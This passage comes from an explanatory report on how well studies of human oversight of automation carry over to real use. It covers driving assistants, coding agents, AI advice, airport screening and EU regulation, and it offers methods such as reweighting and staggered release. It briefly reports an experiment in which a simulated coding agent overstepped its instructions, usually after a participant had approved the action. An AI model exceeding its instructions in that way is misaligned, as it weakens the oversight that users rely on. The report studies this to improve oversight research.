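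Independent research also suggests that people approve too readily. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others. This may be because heavy users approve more and also hear about more incidents, but knowing about the danger doesn't guarantee caution.

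Surveys may miss some of AI's influence, because people don't always notice it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with imaginary purchases in which people often underestimated how much AI summaries of customer reviews had influenced their opinion of a product.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped its instructions, it was usually because a participant had explicitly approved the action. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped fewer of these actions than requiring approval for each one did.

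In both the laboratory and the field, people gave coding agents more freedom as they got used to them, although the change took place within one session in the laboratory and over hundreds in the field. The size of the danger is unknown because nobody has measured what share of dangerous commands users catch in their own work. Anthropic's method could be adapted to measure this because it changes only the text of a request. Researchers could occasionally show consenting developers a false warning sign during ordinary work without running anything dangerous. If experienced users caught fewer of these signs than they had as beginners, complacency would better explain the freedom they give the agent. If they caught as many or more, some of that freedom would be justified.

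## Are the people studied like the people who use the system?

Heavy users of coding agents may differ from beginners in more than experience. Similarly, when a study of volunteers is applied to everyday users, the two groups may differ in ways that affect the result. These differences can even reverse it, as a comparison of car owners with car borrowers shows.

### Owners and borrowers

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed two field studies from the Washington, D.C. area. In one, researchers filmed people for about a year in their own cars, which had adaptive cruise control and some form of lane keeping. They recruited 50 owners but could use the recordings of only 30, because their software could not reliably detect from the other cars' dashboards which systems were on. The owners said they knew and trusted the systems. In the other study,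 120 people each borrowed a car for four weeks, and most had little or no experience of driving automation.

Analysts watched short clips of ordinary driving and noted any side activity, including conversation. The odds ratios below compare driving with both systems on to driving with them off, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Owners | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with both systems on | 50 hours | 10 hours |
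| Clips with a side activity, systems on | 58% | 60% |
| Clips with a side activity, systems off | 47% | 69% |
| Odds ratio, any side activity | 1.54 (1.03 to 2.30) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.86) |
| Odds ratio, activities that use the eyes or hands | 1.81 (1.20 to 2.74) | No significant difference |
| Clips with speeding, systems on | 11% | 19% |
| Clips with speeding, systems off | 17.5% | 16% |

The odds ratio of 1.81 exaggerates how much more often owners were distracted with the systems on. If, for example, they used their eyes or hands for something else in 30% of clips with the systems off, the figure with them on would be about 44%, roughly one and a half times as often. The borrowers' result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the activities they did less often with the systems on were mainly ones like talking to passengers or on a hands-free phone, which are probably less dangerous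 than looking away from the road.

Still, a carmaker that had studied only borrowers would have concluded that its assistant did not increase distraction, which was false for these owners. However, owners sped less with the systems on, while borrowers sped slightly more.

### Ownership, experience or the car?

Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers go through a novelty phase, in which they test the systems and don't fully trust them, and become over-reliant only later. The borrowers may never have left this phase. Five of the owners joined the study less than three months after getting their cars. Excluding them raised the odds ratio for activities that use the eyes or hands from 1.81 to about 2, which fits the explanation but is a small change in a small sample.

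The groups differed in more than experience. Owners had chosen and paid for their cars. They were aged 25 to 77 and mostly men, while the borrowers were aged 25 to 54 and evenly split between men and women. Borrowers also had about 90 minutes of training, while owners had none from the researchers. Training may be one reason the results differed, according to *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), a summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the charity that sponsored the analysis.

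The cars also differed in how much they steered. Twelve of the 30 owners drove Teslas, which actively keep to the centre of the lane. Several of the other cars steered only when they were about to drift out of it, which is not strictly Level 2. The Tesla owners showed no particular difference in side activities between driving with the systems on and off, even though their cars did more of the steering, so the increase must have come mainly from the other owners. Tesla owners did take more long glances at things unrelated to driving when both systems were on, but twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion.

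The method of comparison also differed. For owners, the researchers matched each clip recorded with the systems on to one of the same person driving with the systems off, at a similar speed and time of day. They did not match borrowers' clips this way, so the borrowers' result may partly reflect when and where they used the systems.

No statistical adjustment can separate these explanations, because the groups differed in all these ways at once. To isolate the effect of experience, the researchers would have needed people who had borrowed the same cars for a year, or many more owners who had just bought theirs.

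### The federal study of loaned cars

Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) had already analysed the borrowers for NHTSA in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*. The researchers found side activities in 59.5% of clips with both systems on and 65.4% with neither on, and concluded that drivers were actively supervising the systems. Both reports describe the same 120 people, so the earlier findings are not independent support for the later analysis's results for the borrowers.

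Russell and colleagues' data also cast doubt on the idea that borrowers stayed attentive because they distrusted the systems. At the end of the four weeks, borrowers rated their trust in the steering at 5.9 out of 7 on average and in the speed control at 5.7, though they may still have trusted the systems less than the owners did.

Dunn and colleagues found that crashes and near-crashes were about twice as frequent per minute when at least one system was on, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). Russell and colleagues found no relationship between system use and these events. The two teams grouped the systems differently, and they knew whether a system was on for only 54 events, so a small change in method could easily change the conclusion.

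### Volunteers and exclusions

To join the federal study, people had to accept cameras and a microphone in the car and let the university check their driving record. Someone who habitually texts while driving might well decline. Volunteers also had to drive at least 60 miles on a typical weekday, so they got far more practice in four weeks than most drivers would.

Russell and colleagues then excluded many of the people most likely to crash. They took nobody under 25 or over 54, nobody with a recent conviction for drink-driving or more than two recent driving offences, and nobody on medicines that cause drowsiness. Some of these rules were conditions for insuring the cars. They acknowledge that their participants were probably safer drivers than average.

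Such rules are sensible, but they prevent field trials from showing how a driving assistant affects drunk drivers, such as the one in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash. Researchers can study this in a simulator, where a drunk volunteer can crash safely.

Researchers can also leave out experienced users. The federal researchers did not lend anyone a make of car that they already owned. That makes sense in a study of first use, but it excludes some of the people who most resemble owners. Other researchers study whoever is nearby. Most of the volunteers who followed the evacuation robot were students, and many robot studies draw on a single place, such as homes around Atlanta, a bakery in Osaka or dormitories at Harvard. Whether people will open a door for a robot may depend on whether they have seen delivery robots before and how their neighbours treat strangers, so the Harvard result might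 not hold in Osaka.

Experiments on AI advice often use online workers in place of professionals. These workers are poor substitutes when the professionals know more about the task, as a judge does when assessing a defendant. Using them is a much smaller problem when they are the intended users, as in an experiment on whether members of the public can follow a chatbot's medical advice.

Online participants can now also have an AI program answer for them. This would be especially misleading in a study of whether people catch AI errors. Suppose people catch 50% of the errors, but 10% of the answers come from a program that catches 95%. The study would report that people catch 54.5% (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 95). Questions meant to expose careless participants do little to prevent this, since a language model can answer them easily. Testing participants in a supervised room solves this but usually makes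 the sample smaller and more local.

### Quitters and people who never switch it on

Many people leave long studies early, as in the robot barista study and the four-week chatbot trial. If the people who leave are those who dislike the system, the results describe the people who like it. This may matter little to a company studying long-term users, because people who dislike a product tend to stop using it in ordinary life too. It matters much more when people can't stop using the system, such as nurses whose hospital has bought an AI adviser.

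Some people never use a system because they don't know they have it. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (*Do I have it?*, 2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars, from model year 2021 or later, came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. About 17% wrongly believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% that it had no lane keeping. The researchers checked the answers against a catalogue rather than the cars, so a few of these owners may have been right. Owners who were wrong or unsure often said they lacked information or had never tried the system.

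A field trial that begins with a training session doesn't include drivers who never learn to use the assistant in their car. The trial may therefore overestimate how much an assistant changes the safety of the average car that has one, for better or worse, even if it correctly measures the effect per hour of use.

### Developers who won't work without AI

People may also refuse to give up a system they are attached to, which makes it hard to find a comparison group. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on whether AI speeds up programming. In the first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

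The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, the ten developers who had also been in the first experiment took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that might take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

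Holding back tasks distorts the result. Suppose every task takes four hours by hand, and AI makes no difference to half of them but cuts the other half to one hour. AI then saves 37.5% of the time overall. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 25%.

Random assignment can't fix this, because developers choose their tasks before METR assigns them. The comparison is still fair for the tasks they submit, but those tasks are no longer typical of their work. Unfinished tasks are a worse problem, because they could bias the comparison even for the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If they gave up on the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was.

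METR could instead have assigned each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects it would make the sample of developers less representative. A carmaker that asked owners to give up their driving assistant for six months would have a similar problem, since the owners most willing to agree might be those who hardly used it.

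### Reweighting the sample

If a study includes the right types of people in the wrong proportions, researchers can correct for this. They estimate the effect within each type of user and then average these effects, weighting each by that type's share among real users:

effect in real use = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …

Here e₁ is the effect for the first type of user and w₁ is that type's share, and the shares add up to 1.

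Suppose the carmaker tests its assistant on 80 drivers who are new to it and 20 who are experienced. The effect is the change in the percentage of driving time they spend distracted.

| Type of driver | Effect of the assistant | Share of the study | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −3 points | 80% | 10% |
| Experienced | +10 points | 20% | 90% |
| Average effect | | −0.4 points | +8.7 points |

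The study's simple average suggests that the assistant slightly reduces distraction, but after reweighting it increases distraction considerably.

The right share for each kind of user depends on the question. To predict harm, the carmaker should weight drivers by hours of use, because someone who uses the assistant for ten hours a week will meet about ten times as many failures as someone who uses it for one. Dunn and colleagues' analysis of owners was designed to give each driver equal weight regardless of use, so it describes the average owner rather than the average hour of use.

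Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, 20 people carry 90% of the weight, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 25 people chosen in the right proportions.

The method fails when a type of user is missing from the study. Suppose 5% of real use is by people who have been drinking, and the other 95% is divided between new and experienced drivers as before. The average effect is then

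0.95 × 8.7 + 0.05 × e ≈ 8.3 + 0.05e

where e is the effect for drunk drivers, about which the study provides no evidence. Since e must lie between −100 and +100 points, the average could be anywhere from 3.3 to 13.3. If the carmaker simply ignores drunk drivers, it is assuming that the assistant affects them in the same way as everyone else. Similarly, no weighting of online workers can show what judges would do if none of the workers is a judge.

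Reweighting can also fail when participants differ from real users in a way that nobody measured. Suppose the assistant increases distraction by 5 points among cautious experienced drivers and by 25 points among casual ones. Cautious drivers are more likely to volunteer, so they make up 15 of the study's 20 experienced drivers, and the average effect across all 20 is 10 points, as in the table. But if only half of experienced drivers in real use are cautious, the true average for experienced drivers is 15 points and the overall effect is 13.2 points (0.1 × −3 + 0.9 × 15). Even with the correct share of experienced drivers, the carmaker would underestimate the effect by about a third.

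To correct this, the carmaker would have to measure caution in the study and know how common it is among real users. The federal researchers gave their volunteers a questionnaire about risky driving and used it to spread risk-takers evenly across the car models. They could have used the answers to reweight their results only if a representative sample of owners had answered the same questions.

### When the sample doesn't matter

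If the effect is the same for every type of user, a study of any mix of users gives the right average. Anti-lock brakes help a car stop on a wet road no matter who presses the pedal, so a few test drivers were enough to measure that effect. They were not enough to predict how taxi drivers would take corners in cars with these brakes.

A claim about the direction of an effect requires less, since the effect only has to go in the same direction for everyone. If a buzzer makes both beginners and experienced owners take over sooner, it will do so in any mixture of the two. The effects of the assistance systems in Dunn and colleagues' analysis did not meet even this condition.

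An unrepresentative sample can mislead about how often something happens, even when the effect is the same for everyone. Suppose a buzzer helps every driver take over half a second sooner, but older drivers take a second longer than younger ones with or without it. A study of students would measure the buzzer's benefit correctly but underestimate how many drivers take over too late.

Researchers have to compare people who differ in ways that might matter to find out whether an effect varies between them. Russell and colleagues also had 48 people drive a Tesla on a single trip of about four hours, and again found no increase in side activities with both systems on. This makes the result for borrowers more believable. But these drivers were also using the institute's car and had even less time to get used to it, so the matching results provide hardly any evidence about owners.

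## How can a study be designed so that its result carries over?

Reweighting can correct the mix of people in a study, but it can't fix a study that was too short or that staged failures so often that participants learned to expect them. Researchers have to address those problems when they design the study. The remedies take time and money, and even with them, researchers still can't put people in real danger.

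### How long should a trial last?

Sung and colleagues recommended that studies of household robots last at least two months. A period long enough for a robot vacuum cleaner may be much too short for a driving assistant, so it is better to keep measuring until the results stop changing.

Before the trial, the researchers decide how large a change would matter, say 5 percentage points in the share of driving time spent distracted. They end the trial when the confidence interval for the change between two successive periods lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. If distraction rises by 1 point, with an interval from −1 to 3, the trend is flat enough to stop. If the interval runs from −8 to 10, the trial has too few drivers to tell, and reporting "no significant change" would be misleading.

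The periods should also get longer as the trial goes on. A rise of 1 point a fortnight looks negligible, but it would add up to 26 points in a year. Comparing the first four months with the next four would show a difference of almost 9 points.

Long trials are expensive, and participants drop out. The manufacturer may also update the software halfway through, as Volvo did, which makes it hard to tell whether the drivers or the car changed.

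### Controlled tests during long use

Conditions in ordinary use vary from day to day, so a long trial can show that behaviour changed without showing why. One solution is to repeat the same controlled test at intervals. Strayer and colleagues did this by testing commuters before and after several weeks of using a driving assistant.

Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2015), in *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction Using Task- and Scenario-Based Prototyping*, combined controlled tasks with everyday scenarios. Twelve people came once a week to a house that the University of Hertfordshire had adapted for robot studies. In some weeks they acted out an ordinary morning or afternoon with a robot. In weeks 1, 2, 5 and 8 they did controlled tasks, including carrying 100 plastic balls from the kitchen to the living room with only one hand. From week 2 they did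 this task both alone and with the robot, which had a tray. The runs without the robot showed how much people's experience of the task changed through practice alone.

Participants rated several kinds of workload after each run. Higher scores mean more workload.

| Week | Time pressure, alone | Time pressure, with robot | Effort, alone | Effort, with robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 6.10 | 2.72 | 2.28 |
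| 5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.67 | 2.46 | 1.22 |

A study that ended in week 2 would have shown that the slow robot put people under much more time pressure. By week 5 this disadvantage had disappeared, because people had stopped walking beside the robot and loaded it only when convenient. The effort the robot saved was still growing in week 8, so some measures may take much longer to settle than others.

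These results are only suggestive because the study had just twelve participants. Scores for time pressure with the robot varied very widely in week 2, so a few participants may account for most of the difference. Participants spent only about an hour a week in the house, which is much less practice than an owner would get.

Another drawback of repeated tests is that people get better at the test itself. A carmaker could check for this by giving some owners their first test only after six months. If these owners perform like those who have taken it several times, practice at the test made little difference.

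### False bombs in real luggage

Many airports test their security staff during ordinary work. A system called threat image projection occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the system added it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. When a screener misses a projected threat, a message appears on the screen, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

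In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests from four years at a European airport, where the screening system added images of threats to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for projected images. Screeners whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a covert item. Projected threats therefore have relative but not absolute validity. The covert tests don't give the true detection rate for smugglers either, since the airport chose the items and where to hide them.

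It takes many tests to tell good screeners from lucky ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a set of tests has reliability r₁, a set k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener usually gave a reliability of 0.7. Four times as many images would raise it to about 0.9. If a car tested its driver once a month, 100 tests would take more than eight years. A carmaker could therefore use such tests to measure its customers as a group, but not to rate individual drivers.

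Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners judged about a third of the images to be unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same team had 83 screeners search images from a large airport on a computer. Screeners found the threat about 6.5 percentage points more often when it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. This occurred in about one image in six, so it adds only about 1 point (6.5/6) to the airport's detection rate of 88%.

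The choice of bag mattered much more. The system often projected threats into nearly empty bags or trays, whereas a terrorist would presumably choose a full bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded these simple images, detection was about 10 points lower.

Repetition is harder to rule out as a problem. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had to replace only a tenth of its images each year, and screeners detected a growing share of the projected threats over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or were recognizing bombs they had seen before.

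Inserted tests also change the behaviour they measure, because they make threats more common and so reduce the prevalence effect. Airports run them permanently, partly for this reason. But a carmaker that tested drivers regularly during a trial and then sold the car without the tests would overestimate how watchful owners would be. Adding tests very slowly, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, limits this problem.

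### Releasing a system in stages

A company can choose at random who receives a system first and compare the first recipients with those still waiting, as in the crash experiment suggested earlier for driving assistants. If it introduces the system in three or more stages, it can also see whether the benefit lasts.

In this invented example, 30 hospitals adopt an AI adviser on three different dates. The figures are missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

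| Hospitals | Previous year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that start in January | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Ten that start in July | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Ten that start the next January | 20 | 18 | 16 |

At the hospitals that started using the AI in January, missed diagnoses fell by 6 in the first half of the year. They also fell by 2 at hospitals without it, so the AI accounts for only 4. In the second half, the hospitals that had just started using it did better by 4 than those still waiting, while the January group did slightly worse than those still waiting. All the AI users had the same software by then, so the January group's benefit had worn off with use, not because of an update.

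It is often better to randomise whole hospitals than individual patients. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, as may have happened in Poland, then in a trial that switches the AI on for every other patient, the comparison group will get worse care than it would from doctors who don't use AI.

Staggered release takes little extra work for software, which companies often release in stages anyway, though they may start with volunteers, who may differ from later users. Its main drawback is that some people have to wait for something that may help them. The comparison also ends when the last group receives the system, so a one-year wait is too short to show effects that take three years to appear.

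### A real car on a simulated road

The takeover times Eriksson measured in the simulator and on the road were hard to compare, partly because the controls differed. Researchers can avoid that difference by using a real car in the simulator.

*Evaluating In-Car Tasks' Distraction Effects with Drive-In Lab* (Kujala and Sarkar, 2025) describes a Finnish laboratory that can connect any passenger car to a simulated road. According to the University of Jyväskylä's *Drive-In Lab*, drivers see a 180-degree view ahead and the traffic behind them in the car's own mirrors. The researchers compare how well drivers keep their distance from the car ahead when using the car's screen and when only driving. They also account for how quickly each driver brakes, because the same lapse is more dangerous for someone who reacts slowly.

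In the laboratory's first tests, 64 drivers tried ten tasks with the controls of a Kia EV9 and a Volkswagen ID.7. The Volkswagen was generally more distracting but did better on some tasks, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *IT faculty research awarded at prestigious conference on human-computer interaction* (2025).

The university says that the results support conclusions about inattention in real traffic. This is plausible for the ranking of tasks, since the screens and menus are the real ones. But the drivers knew they couldn't crash, so only a comparison on the road could confirm the size of the effects. They were also new to both cars and received no instructions. That is a fair test of driving a hire car, but an owner will soon learn where the menus are, which could shrink the gap between the two cars.

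### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare to show up in any trial, and others first appear after an update. To find them, a company has to record near misses as well as accidents, along with the software version and the total amount of use.

Monitoring is a much better test of a laboratory result if the company states its prediction in advance. If a carmaker predicts that drivers will miss two failures per million hours, it should see about six misses in three million hours. If it sees 15, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of 15 or more would be only about 0.1% if the prediction were right. A carmaker that made no prediction could easily decide afterwards that 15 was acceptable.

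Customers face the danger before anyone has measured it, so monitoring is a poor substitute for earlier tests. But it is the only remedy here that covers everyone who uses the system.

### Dangers that nobody may stage

The bomb a screener sees in this kind of test is only an image projected onto the X-ray of a bag, so it can't do any harm, and the screener checks the bag again afterwards. But a carmaker can't switch off the automatic steering on a motorway to see whether the owner notices. Even if the owner agreed to this in advance, it would endanger people in other cars who had not.

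People can consent to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen, so the tests can still surprise them. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study agreed to this. But the tests have to be harmless. In driving studies, this probably limits researchers to false warnings on the road or failures on a closed track.

Researchers can also examine recordings of ordinary driving and ask what would have happened if the assistant had failed at a randomly chosen moment. If drivers were about to look away for two seconds or more at 4% of those moments, they would have been slow to see at least 4% of these hypothetical failures, and possibly more, because people can look at the road without noticing a problem. The share for real failures could be below 4% if drivers look away mainly where the assistant is unlikely to fail.

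Only simulations or real incidents can answer some questions, such as how many tired owners would notice at night that their car had not detected a stationary lorry. A simulator study can estimate the share, but its participants face no real danger and lack the habits that owners form over years. Crash investigations cover owners in real danger with those habits, but they leave out the drivers who noticed in time.

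### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act allows companies to test high-risk AI in real conditions before selling it but does not generally require them to. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this permission from listed uses, such as AI in the courts, to regulated products such as medical devices. It also lets member states allow similar tests of AI in cars and some other products. Article 60 of the Act lets a test last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. That is long enough for many novelty effects to fade but probably too short to count rare accidents.

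The amendment, which postponed the main rules for high-risk AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The current dates below are from the amendment and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Each country has at least one "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test AI under official supervision | 2 August 2027 |
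| The Commission publishes guidance and a template for plans to monitor AI after sale | 2 September 2027 |
| Rules apply to listed high-risk uses, including the rules on human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A company that waits for the monitoring template may have only three months to prepare.

Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own rules. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 assistants, requires cars to monitor the driver's attention and to be tested on tracks and public roads before approval. These tests mainly check how the car behaves, not whether owners stay attentive for months. After sale, carmakers must collect safety data and report to the approval authority at least once a year, which could provide some of the missing evidence about attention.

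In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence is often a test on stored cases, sometimes with doctors reading the same images with and without the AI. Manufacturers can get advance approval for a plan of software changes, so the original test may have been done on an older version. They must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, but if a doctor overlooks a polyp because the AI did not mark it, the error will probably never be discovered.

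### A checklist for safety evidence

A study that demonstrates a hazard can be useful even if it does badly on most of these questions, but one cited as proof of safety needs good answers to nearly all of them.

1. Is the claim about whether something can happen, which option is better, or how often people will come to harm? Does the study measure that?
2. Who took part, and who refused, dropped out or was ineligible?
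3. How many hours had participants used the system, and were the results still changing at the end?
4. How often did the system fail in the study, and how often does it fail in real use?
5. What did participants stand to lose by being careless, and did they know that someone was watching?
6. Did the researchers measure harm, or something that may not track it, such as glances or detection rates?
7. Was there a comparison group on the same kinds of roads, or with similar patients, over the same period?
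8. Which version did they test, and what has changed since?
9. Has anyone compared the prediction with results after release, including the total amount of use?
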